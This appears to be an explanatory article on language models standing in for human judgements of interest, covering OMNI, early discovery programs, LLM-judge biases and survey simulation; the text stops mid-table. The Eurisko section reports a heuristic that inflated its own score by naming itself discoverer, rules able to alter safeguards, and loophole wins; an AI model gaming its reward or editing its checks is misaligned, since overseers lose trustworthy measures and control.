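# Language Models as Proxies for Human Judgement of Value and Interest

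## What it means for a language model to stand in for human judgement

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, mostly from text written by people, so its answers carry some information about what people enjoy, admire, find tedious or think wrong. Researchers and companies have begun to use language models in place of human raters to choose what a learning system practises next, rank research ideas, simulate survey respondents and produce the scores that train other models. In each case the model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that people care about but cannot measure directly or cheaply.

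A simulated robot in a kitchen may be able to practise any task its designers can describe, but most of those tasks are too hard for it at any given moment. A standard remedy is to favour tasks that show learning progress, meaning that the robot's success rate on them is currently changing. This still leaves far too many tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a robot could rearrange silverware indefinitely, because every slightly new configuration is a new task that it can learn. The paper's equivalent in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, is "collect N wood", with N from 2 to 10. A person watching would stop the agent early, but nobody can watch a whole training run. *OMNI* therefore uses a language model to predict, from the agent's existing skills, what people would find interesting for it to learn next.

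A model judge is a language model that rates, ranks or chooses in place of a person. A model of interestingness is a model judge that judges which task, idea or object people would find interesting. Raters are the people whose judgements are used to check the model judge.

### Why text might teach a model what people value

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run it over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the actual next word. In post-training, they change how it answers, using example answers and people's choices between outputs. They often use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which output people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the language model.

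Pretraining text is full of value judgements, so a language model can learn about them without being taught explicitly. A film review that begins by complaining about two wasted hours seldom ends in five stars, and a model that predicts the ending well has learned how the complaint bears on the rating. A model can learn in the same way from threads in which programmers recommend a first project to a beginner, or from a letter to the council about a bus route. Zhang and colleagues argue that because people naturally write about what they find interesting or boring, a model trained on enough of their writing has already absorbed the distinction.

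The argument shows that the information is available, but not that the model reproduces it faithfully. People who write more have more influence on the model. Gaps in the text are also hard to interpret. A topic may be missing because nobody cares about it or because it is truly new, and a judgement of interest is supposed to pick out what is new. Post-training then shifts the answers towards the preferences of a much smaller group, so a finished assistant's judgement combines those of many writers and a few raters with the developer's instructions.

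### Interest, value, and two claims that sound alike

Interestingness here means how worthwhile and new a person finds something to learn, pursue or attend to. Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same words and concede that those words are hard to define explicitly. Interestingness is always relative to a person. For example, prime numbers are new to a child but not to the child's teacher. Value is broader, and means how good, important or right a person thinks something is, whether or not it is new. Clean water has great value but very little interest for people who have always had it.

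"People would find this interesting" is a prediction that anyone can check by asking people. Calling something "worth pursuing" endorses it and commits the speaker to a reason for acting, and no survey can settle whether that reason is good. Many people would find a celebrity's divorce interesting, but hardly anyone would endorse a research programme on it. A careful repeat of an old drug trial may interest nobody and still deserve funding. Someone who acts on a model's prediction of interest has made the endorsement themselves, without help from the model.

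The two claims also differ in timing. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, an account of an early program for mathematical discovery, remarked in a footnote that one can judge a new concept "worthwhile" only in hindsight. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested a similar claim on Mathlib, the main library of machine-checked mathematics for the Lean proof assistant. He treated a result as interesting if mathematicians had singled it out, for instance by listing it among a file's main results. His score is the probability that a method ranks a singled-out item above one that nobody singled out, so 0.5 is chance. For theorems, data on later use added nothing to features available on the day of the proof. For definitions, form at the time of writing scored only 0.609, while later use scored 0.677. Singling out is only a proxy for interest, as Gangloff says, but the difference suggests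 that Lenat's remark holds only for some objects.

### Average, spread and individual

A model judge can aim to predict the average judgement of a group, the spread of judgements within the group, or the judgement of one particular person. Suppose ten people rate a lecture from 1 to 9, and five give it 9 while the other five give it 1. A model that answers 5 matches the average exactly, but its answer doesn't show that the group was split, and it is off by four points for every listener. A model that answers 9 half the time and 1 half the time, at random, would reproduce the spread but would be right about any one listener only half the time.

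The right target depends on the use. A curriculum for a simulated robot may need only the average human judgement, but a simulated opinion poll needs the spread of judgements across people, and a reading list for one student needs that student's own judgement.

How much the choice costs depends on how much people differ, and Gangloff offers a way to put a number on that. He describes each theorem by a set of measurable features, such as the length of its statement and the depth of the chain of results beneath its proof. Each evaluator then has a list of weights $w_c$, recording how much that evaluator cares about each feature, and he splits the list into a part $w_0$ common to everyone and a personal deviation $\delta_c$. The share of an evaluator's judgement that the common part captures is

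$$s_c = \frac{A_c(w_0) - \tfrac12}{A_c(w_c) - \tfrac12},$$

where $A_c(w)$ is the ranking score just described. For the contributors who mark main results in Mathlib, their own weights reach 0.783 and the common weights 0.758, so the common part keeps 0.258 of 0.283, or 91%. For curated lists of famous theorems it keeps 99%, and for theorems that the community has given a name, 98%. Individual taste exists all the same. When Gangloff estimated an author's deviations separately on two halves of that author's papers, the halves agreed four to six times more than random sets of papers from the same field did, though the deviations were small beside the common weights.

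In mathematics, a model that captures the average captures most of what these features can express. The figure may not hold for films or politics, because Gangloff's evaluators share an education and a canon, and he notes that their agreement may reflect what they have learned to value together.

### Fifty years of hand-written measures

Long before language models existed, researchers tried to build machines that could tell the interesting from the dull by using a formula or a set of rules. The results of those attempts explain much of the appeal of learning the distinction from text instead.

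AM, Lenat's program of 1976, started with 115 simple concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It kept a list of possible tasks with reasons for each, and repeatedly carried out the task with the best reasons. Some of the rules rated concepts, and according to Gangloff's summary, a rating could depend on how many examples a concept had or on its links to concepts that already rated highly. One rule was to look at whatever a function sends to an extreme value. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, this rule picks out the numbers with as few divisors as possible, which are the primes. AM also arrived at multiplication and at the conjecture that every number factorises uniquely into primes. By Lenat's own account, it found no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own.

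AM then stalled. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, explained that AM had been altering short pieces of code in the programming language LISP, and that short LISP code happens to express a lot of useful mathematics. Once AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same alterations mostly stopped producing anything good. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced the limit to AM's inability to find new rules for the new fields it opened up. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, found a further weakness in AM's step from sets to numbers. This step produced only collections of identical tokens, which the rule responsible could not process any further. Lenat named these collections "Numbers", so part of the judgement that observers credited to AM was his.

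Eurisko, the successor to AM, could rewrite its own heuristics. Each concept and rule had a Worth score between 0 and 1000 that rose or fell with its past performance. The score of one new heuristic, H59, quickly rose to 999. Lenat found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could access all of the program's code, including any safeguard, so he eventually walled off a small part of the code that the rest could not modify.

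Eurisko used the same search to win a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, largely through loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to operate the ship. Lenat was content with this because he wanted to win the game and did not claim to have advanced naval science. In mathematics, where no referee declares a winner, Eurisko spent about a quarter of its time on what Lenat called "awful concepts", and he considered even that an improvement on AM. During the fleet design, he reviewed the output after about every twelve hours of machine time, removing heuristics he judged bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first tournament win and Eurisko about 40%.

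Simon Colton began developing HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, in 1996. In the memoir *Adventures in Mathematical Reasoning* (2020), one of his advisers recalls warning him off number theory, where HR later made a number of discoveries. *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) describes how HR gathers examples of the objects under study, builds new concepts from old ones using fixed production rules, conjectures relations between them, tries to prove or refute the conjectures, and evaluates the results. Its scores measured novelty, surprisingness, applicability and comprehensibility.

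In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested which of HR's measures led a program to the most concepts from a list that mathematicians already recognise. Novelty did about as badly as choosing at random. Comprehensibility, which favours simple constructions, did best, but used alone it gives a program no reason to move beyond its starting definitions, because nothing is simpler than they are. They also report that a more elaborate measure, which rewarded depth of construction and connections to other concepts, often gave very high scores to irrelevant items from the start of the run. AM's practice of rating a concept by its links risks the same problem.

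Two other proposals dropped the mathematical content altogether. Jürgen Schmidhuber's compression progress counts an observation as interesting when it lets the agent compress its own history better. If the agent needed 1,000 bits to store its past and a newly found regularity reduces that to 900, it receives a reward of 100. Pure noise brings no reward because it never becomes more compressible, and neither does thoroughly familiar material, because the agent can't compress it any further. But the agent is rewarded for any new regularity, however pointless, so a machine that printed number sequences generated by an endless supply of arbitrary rules would occupy it forever.

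Novelty search, introduced by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who both later co-wrote OMNI, drops the goal and keeps the candidates that behave least like anything found so far. A search can easily score well by producing many solutions that differ only superficially and achieve nothing, such as a walking robot that falls over in a new spot each time. Gangloff observes that both proposals define interest relative to the agent and its history, which leaves out what people would find worth pursuing.

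Zhang and colleagues read this record as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once it becomes a target, and their conclusion that writing the criterion by hand is unlikely ever to work is a little too strong. In Gangloff's Mathlib data, the ratio of proof length to statement length scored 0.685 on main results, while a combination of hand-chosen features scored 0.783, and a language model that could read the proof only tied with the combination. Unlike AM and HR, the combination used weights that Gangloff had fitted to choices mathematicians had made. The language model did better on ordinary research papers, where a proof leaves most of its dependencies unstated, scoring 0.669 against 0.626 for features of the proof. The case for using a language model is therefore strongest where nobody has laid out the structure of what is being judged, which is true of most things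 people judge.

### New and learnable, but to whom?

A formal definition from 2024 brings the missing person back in. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that turns out a sequence of artefacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which might be aircraft designs or strategies for a game. An observer studies the artefacts up to time $t$ and uses them to predict a later one, $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how bad that prediction is. The system is novel to this observer if

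$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that for an observer who stops learning at time $t$, something still harder to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that having seen more of the past always makes a given artefact easier to predict. A system that is both novel and learnable is open-ended for that observer.

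Novelty and learnability each rule out cases that the other would allow. A television showing random static is learnable for a while, but it offers nothing new once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. If someone keeps switching the set to an arbitrary new kind of noise, the novelty continues, but the earlier channels don't help the observer learn the next one. Open-endedness depends just as much on the observer. A stream of aircraft designs is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the novelty, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, who can follow every design but finds none of them new.

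Hughes and colleagues locate interest in the observer's choice of loss, though their conditions never use the word "interesting". They do so because the features that count towards the loss are the ones the observer has decided are useful to learn about. They require the observer to fix that choice before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the observer could discard the system's output, invent artefacts to its own liking and call the system open-ended.

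This leaves the choice of observer open, and Hughes and colleagues say that the choice matters a great deal. They give humans priority, but "human" does not specify a single observer, just as "listener" did not in the lecture hall. Since no person can observe from inside a training run, they propose a proxy observer, a component that steers the system towards what the real observer outside would find novel and learnable. They suggest using language models and related models as the proxy. In OMNI, one of their examples, a task's novelty depends on the agent's record of tasks, while its worth depends on what people in general would find interesting. OMNI's observer therefore combines two viewpoints that no actual person has together.

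A proxy observer may also find a sequence open-ended for longer than the people it represents would. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles. The sequence stays open-ended until the reader's memory fills up, after which they forget definitions and find later articles harder to follow. A machine with a larger memory could keep finding the articles new and learnable well past that point. Hughes and colleagues give this as a reason to put human observers first where safety is concerned.

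## How a judgement is drawn out of a text-trained model

A program that uses a model judge needs a choice or a number, but a language model only assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every token that could begin the answer. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Someone who wants a judgement therefore has to write a question that can be answered with one of a few known tokens, such as "yes" and "no" or the digits 1 to 9, and then decide how to read the result, and both decisions affect the judgement.

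### Yes or no

In the simplest format, the model labels an item. Suppose a library wants to know which evening talks would interest its members. The prompt, the text given to the model, might list a few past talks, each followed by "interesting" or "not interesting", and end with an unlabelled new talk. A language model tends to continue a pattern, so the most likely next token is a label for the new talk. The examples set the form of the answer and show where the line between the two labels lies.

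Without examples, the line between "yes" and "no" can end up where almost everything is a "yes". In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) took 1,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and asked five paid online workers per photograph whether it was interesting. They also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, five times per photograph. At least four of the five workers agreed on 91.9% of the photographs, and in 99.9% of those cases they agreed on "yes". GPT-4o matched the workers' majority on 92.9% of all the photographs. On those where at least four workers agreed, it matched them 93.6% of the time, less than the 99.9% that a program always answering "yes" would have scored. Abdullahu and Grabner suspect that both people and models start looking for something interesting when they are asked whether a photograph is interesting.

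### Scores, and the probabilities behind them

A score carries more information than a label. The prompt describes a scale, perhaps from 1 for a talk nobody would attend to 9 for one that would fill the hall, and the model prints a digit. Most programs keep the digit and throw away the probabilities behind it. Suppose the model gives one talk a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 4. If the software takes the likeliest digit, both talks score 7. The expected score instead weights each possible score $s$ by its probability:

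$$\bar{s} = \sum_s s\,P(s).$$

Weighting each score by its probability gives $0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 8 = 7.4$ for one talk and $0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 4 = 5.8$ for the other. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes many of the contradictions between a judge's scores and its own comparisons to the information lost by keeping only the most likely digit.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the likeliest score with the expected score on pairs of answers for which people's preference was already known. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, it raised accuracy on one standard set of pairs from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of that gain came from breaking ties. Both answers had the same likeliest score in 35% of the pairs, and the expected score was right in 69% of those.

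Asking for a written explanation before the score also made the result worse in 30 of 40 cases. Once a model has written one line of argument, its probabilities bunch around the score that argument supports. When GPT-4o scored single answers, writing an explanation first reduced the typical spread of its probabilities from about 10% of the scale's length to about 4%.

The choice of scale also affects the scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The students' average score agreed best with the models' average on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. When the task was to judge the quality of open-ended writing, a single model's scores on different scales disagreed noticeably even after conversion to a common range. The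 best scale differed between the six sources of items, each of which supplied only 25, so the study doesn't establish 0–5 as a general rule. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that the best range changed with the judge and the dataset, though weighting scores by their probabilities usually helped. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores, or the criteria, also shifts the score of a single item.

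### Comparing pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two talks they would rather attend than to give either one a number. In a pairwise prompt, the model sees two items and picks the better one, so it doesn't need a threshold for what counts as good. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared the reliability of single scores and pairwise judgements, meaning how consistently each distinguished between AI systems. Reliability ranged from 0.600 to 0.798 for single scores, while the cautious lower estimates for pairwise judgements were 0.824 and 0.934.

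A list of wins and losses is not yet a scale. The usual way to build one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}, \qquad \theta_i = \ln p_i.$$

Suppose the library compares talks on bees, glaciers and tax law, with 30 comparisons for each pair. Bees beat glaciers 20 times, glaciers beat tax law 20 times, and bees beat tax law 24 times. Bees therefore have 44 wins, glaciers 30 and tax law 16. The best-fitting strengths are those for which each talk's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, $W_i$. One way to find them is to start every strength at 1 and repeatedly replace it with

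$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} 30/(p_i + p_j)}.$$

In the first round, every denominator is $15 + 15 = 30$, so the strengths become 1.47, 1.00 and 0.53. The second round gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46, and the values settle in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. These strengths predict that bees beat glaciers with probability $4/6$, glaciers beat tax law with probability $2/3$, and bees beat tax law with probability $4/5$, matching the observed shares exactly. Only the ratios matter, because doubling every strength changes none of the predictions.

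The result gives the order of the talks and the distances between them, and it can predict a comparison that nobody has made. The method assumes that the talks can be placed on a single scale. If bees beat glaciers 20 to 10, glaciers beat tax law 20 to 10 and tax law beat bees 20 to 10, then every talk has 30 wins and all three fitted strengths are equal. The judge would appear indifferent, although its preferences are circular.

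A forced choice can also produce a winner where hardly any difference exists. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. When the answers were scored one at a time, those in a pair differed on average by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges still picked winners. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), superficial features, such as an assertive tone, also sway pairwise choices more easily than they sway single scores. Pairwise choices can be more reliable despite this, because a judge that always rewards assertiveness is consistent.

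### Which item comes first

A model's choice between two items often depends on the order in which they are shown. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 model judges the same pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The distance ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, for which one position won about 69% of the time. Newer models did not always do better. The distance was 0.083 for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and 0.045 for the older GPT-4o. Asking a model again does not reveal the bias, since Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favouring one position.

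The effect also depends on the task. In Norman and colleagues' data, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a modest bias of 0.041. *BayesJudge* (2026) had the same model compare summaries of articles and found 908 pairs in which the verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first both times in only one. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost no position effect in five judges, at most 0.04, but tested them on pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so the judges could avoid choosing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, notes that order matters most when two items are close in quality. Judgements of interest are likely to involve many such pairs.

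The standard remedy is to present each pair in both orders and average the results, or to discard pairs whose verdict changes. In the experiments of *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the first position was worth 8.6 percentage points, more than the typical difference between systems that the comparison was meant to detect. Another option is to add a term for order to the Bradley-Terry formula, as *DIAL* (2026) does:

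$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid i \text{ comes first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j + \beta)}}.$$

If two talks are equally strong and $\beta = -0.5$, the talk that comes first wins 38% of the time. Estimating $\beta$ separately keeps this order effect from biasing the estimated strengths.

Neither method can supply a preference the model doesn't have. *LCES* (2025) graded essays by comparing them in pairs, and in one collection the small model Mistral-7B changed its choice on 51.4% of pairs when the order of the two essays was switched. Correcting for order raised its agreement with human grades on that collection only from 0.510 to 0.536, where 1 is perfect agreement.

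### Length, layout and wording

A judge may also reward an item for its presentation. Soumik wrote pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge would call a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to zero for GPT-4o, and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the shorter answer slightly more often.

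Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. But they used a single set of instructions and ordinary pairs, in which length varies along with other features. Soumik's test isolates length better, though it used only 50 pairs.

Layout had a larger effect than length in his data. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, by margins of 0.40 to 0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Anyone who asks a model to rank research ideas or talks should therefore first put the descriptions into the same format and make them similar in length.

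The wording of the question also matters. Yagubyan rewrote his prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases he tested. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found a more systematic effect in arithmetic problems, where including the word "more" or "less" in a comparison pushed models towards that answer, even when the question was logically the same. Those problems have correct answers, so a difference in taste can't explain the shift.

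Claims within a prompt can influence the verdict even more. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied judges that inspect a record of an AI agent's work. Prompts that asserted a particular fault moved the verdict far more than prompts that asked the judge to check for it, and the assertion had the most influence when the prompt attributed it to an expert in the field. On four of the five datasets, claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than claims of success did. If a library adds "our members loved this speaker last year" to its prompt, the model's judgement may do little more than repeat the library's own opinion.

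### GPT-4o on what makes a photograph interesting

Since almost every photograph had counted as interesting by itself, Abdullahu and Grabner turned to pairs. They placed each of their 1,000 photographs in five random pairs, 2,500 in all, and asked five online workers per pair which image interested them more. The 553 workers earned one cent per answer. At least four of the five agreed on 56.3% of the pairs. Random answers would have produced that much agreement on 37.5%, so people shared some taste but also differed a great deal.

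GPT-4o saw every pair of images in both orders. For 36% of the pairs, it chose the second image in both orders. Abdullahu and Grabner dropped these pairs and kept the remaining 1,599. On those, GPT-4o matched the majority of workers 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rate was 73.8% when at least four workers agreed and 56.5% when they were split.

These figures somewhat overstate the model's agreement with people, because they leave out the pairs on which it had no stable preference. If each discarded pair counted as a coin toss, overall agreement would fall to about 60%. GPT-4o still did better than the alternatives on the pairs where people agreed. A model trained on Flickr users' favourite photographs reached 69.6%, a model of beauty 68.3%, and the number of comments on a photograph 68.0%. Predicted memorability scored 35.5%, so people tended to prefer the image predicted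 to be less memorable.

GPT-4o and the workers agreed on 94% of comparisons involving trains and stations, but on only 40% to 47% of those involving musicians on stage. One pair showed a bird and a metal sculpture that looked like an insect. All five workers chose the bird, with explanations such as "I like birds", while GPT-4o chose the sculpture every time and cited its craftsmanship. Abdullahu and Grabner suggest that the workers may not have looked closely enough to notice that it was a sculpture.

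They then used the labels to train a much smaller model that could rank any photograph. An existing image model called CLIP turns each photograph into a list of numbers $x$. The ranking model learns a list of weights $w$ and predicts that image 0 beats image 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x_0 - w \cdot x_1)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\theta = w \cdot x$. The strength now comes from the content of the image, so the model can score photographs that nobody has compared. Abdullahu and Grabner trained it on half of the data, tested it on the other half and repeated this 50 times with different splits.

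| Labels used for training | Accuracy on people's choices | Accuracy on GPT-4o's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People's | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o's | 73.4% | 84.8% |

The ranking model was about four percentage points less accurate at predicting people's choices when trained on GPT-4o's labels instead of human ones, which may be acceptable when human labels are expensive. GPT-4o's choices were easier to predict from an image than people's were (bottom right figure), which suggests that its taste is more uniform than that of a crowd. On a different collection, of film frames, both versions of the model predicted people's choices only about 59% of the time, so little of what the model learned from either set of labels carried over.

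### Trying to get a spread of answers

These formats produce one verdict or score for each item, which suits someone who wants the average judgement of a group. To see the spread of judgements, someone might ask the model the same question many times. Software can pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

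Yagubyan ran each of his comparisons 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the answers to a question differed from the most common one, but the share ranged from zero on around a third of the questions to 56% on one. A majority vote over 11 runs was enough, on average, to recover the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

Running a model repeatedly is a poor way to find out how much people differ. The answers all come from a single set of probabilities rather than from people with different upbringings and interests. Further runs measure those probabilities more precisely but don't bring them closer to the views of any population. An operator can also widen or narrow the spread of answers by changing the temperature, which has no effect on how much people disagree. In the photograph study, five runs of GPT-4o gave at least four matching answers on 95.5% of the pairs, while five people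 did so on only 56.3%, so treating the runs as people would have greatly overstated how much people agree.

The expected score has the same limitation. A model that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 9 may be uncertain how to rate a talk, or it may have learned that the audience would be divided, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

Describing a person in the prompt is a more direct attempt to get different answers. Abdullahu and Grabner told GPT-4o that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and aged 25 to 34 or 45 to 54. With stereotyped images, GPT-4o judged a car more interesting when told it was a man and a pink flower more interesting when told it was a woman. They also ran all eight combinations of these traits on 500 pairs of everyday photographs. After they removed every pair with an order error, 116 remained, and for each of these GPT-4o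 gave the same answer under all eight descriptions. The filter probably exaggerates this result, since pairs that pass all eight order tests tend to have an obvious winner.

### What post-training does to the spread

Pretraining exposes a model to many writers who disagree, so its probabilities should reflect some of that disagreement. Post-training then teaches it to answer as one helpful assistant. To see how much of the disagreement is lost, researchers compare a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with post-trained versions of the same model.

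Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used 10,000 answers from the World Values Survey, covering six questions in twelve countries. The model predicted each answer from a description of the respondent of about 60 words, which included age, country, religion and general values. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a score of 1 means that both were equally spread out. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22. Tulu 3, a post-trained version, scored 0.59 after the first stage of post-training, in which it learned from example answers. It scored 0.64 after a stage that used preferences between answers, and 0.60 after one that used rewards for verifiably correct answers. The first stage hardly changed the share of exactly correct predictions, which went from 50.3% to 51.2%.

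The loss was smaller for five rich Western countries than for the other seven. Before post-training, the ratio was about the same for both groups (1.21 and 1.22). After the first stage, it was 0.81 for the Western group and 0.43 for the rest. When predicting how respondents would rate whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, GPT-4o gave 1 for every respondent, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44.

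A ratio below 1 is not always a mistake. People who fit the same description still give different answers, so even a perfect predictor would keep only about 0.31 of the spread if it had to give one best answer per description. The base model's extra spread was partly noise, since its predictions were further from individual answers than those of the Tulu versions, but its overall distribution of answers was the closest to the real one of all the models tested. Raising the temperature did not restore the lost spread in two models that Ziaei had trained further on survey answers. In one, raising it from 0 to 1 moved the ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51.

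Post-trained models do better when asked about the group directly, for example what percentage of its members would choose each answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared this with having the model answer repeatedly as one member of the group, using 59 Pew Research Center questions on economic opinion and three models, each in base and post-trained versions. The table gives the average distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real one. Lower is better, and spreading the answers evenly over all the options would score 0.582.

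| Model | Answering as a person: base | Answering as a person: post-trained | Stating percentages: base | Stating percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Post-training made models' answers for members of the same group too similar and exaggerated the differences between groups. When the three post-trained models answered as individuals, two did worse than an even spread. Their answers also shared far more two-word phrases with one another than the base models' answers did, even at a temperature of 1.5. The post-trained models made differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, about twice as large as they really were, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size.

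The two larger post-trained models were nevertheless better than their base versions at stating the percentages. They had retained information about public disagreement, but it no longer showed up when they answered as individuals. Ziaei saw something similar when he had GPT-4o state a distribution for the question about wife-beating and then sampled answers from that distribution. The answers regained their spread, but the share of correct individual predictions fell by 12 percentage points.

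Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answers as an assistant playing a respondent, so the same assistant character influences every respondent it plays. They allow for a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes a model's output less varied. The largest model they compared in both base and post-trained versions has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They could not make the same comparison for the strongest systems because developers do not release the base versions.

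## Steering open-ended search by what a model finds interesting

A language model can help choose what a simulated robot practises next without being very accurate, because a wrong choice wastes only some training time. Zhang and colleagues' OMNI system established this approach by combining learning progress with a language model's judgements of which tasks are boring.

### Tracking what the agent is learning

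OMNI's agents learn by reinforcement learning: they try actions and become more likely to repeat the ones that earned a reward. At regular intervals a program tests the agent on every task. Some tasks succeed now and then by luck, so the program compares the agent's success rate $t$ with the rate $t_0$ of an agent that acts at random:

$$t_{\text{norm}} = \frac{t - t_0}{1 - t_0}.$$

If the agent succeeds 60% of the time and random actions succeed 20% of the time, the corrected rate is $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. Zhang and colleagues added this correction to an existing method.

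The program keeps two running averages of the corrected rate. After each test, the fast average $p_{\text{recent}}$ moves a tenth of the way towards the new result, and the slow average $p_{\text{gradual}}$ moves a tenth of the way towards the fast one. When the agent starts to succeed, the fast average rises first and a gap opens. When the agent stops improving, the slow average catches up and the gap closes. Learning progress is the size of this gap after an adjustment $f$:

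$$LP = \left| f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}}) \right|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1\,(1 - 2p)}.$$

The adjustment stretches differences near zero and shrinks differences near one. Suppose an agent has always failed to make a pickaxe and then scores 0.5 on one test. The fast average rises to 0.05 and the slow one to 0.005. The adjustment widens the gap between them from 0.045 to 0.278. On a task the agent has nearly mastered, the same gap, between 0.905 and 0.95, shrinks to 0.006. The agent therefore spends most of its time on tasks it has just begun to manage. A falling success rate also opens a gap, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.

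### Asking the model what is boring

An agent may be improving both at making its first pickaxe and at collecting a seventh piece of wood, so its learning progress can't show which task is more interesting. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to judge this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Their prompt describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible and lists the tasks the player can already do well. GPT-3 then labels each of the other tasks "True" if it is interesting and "False" if it isn't.

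Three worked examples come before the question. In one, the player can already collect wood. In that example's answers, collecting one, two or three pieces of wood is uninteresting, and everything else on the list, such as placing a furnace, is interesting.

The program first labels the task with the highest success rate, which might be collecting wood, as interesting without prompting GPT-3. GPT-3 then picks out the remaining tasks, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, that would bore a player who can already do the first. The program labels the unlabelled task with the highest success rate, perhaps placing a table, as interesting and prompts GPT-3 again. It repeats this until every task has a label.

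The program multiplies the sampling weight of any task labelled "boring" by 0.001, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. The table shows the effect on three tasks with invented weights.

| Task | Weight before | Share of practice before | Weight after | Share of practice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.05 | 11.1% | 0.05 | 33.3% |
| Collect seven wood (boring) | 0.30 | 66.7% | 0.0003 | 0.2% |
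| Make a pickaxe | 0.10 | 22.2% | 0.10 | 66.5% |

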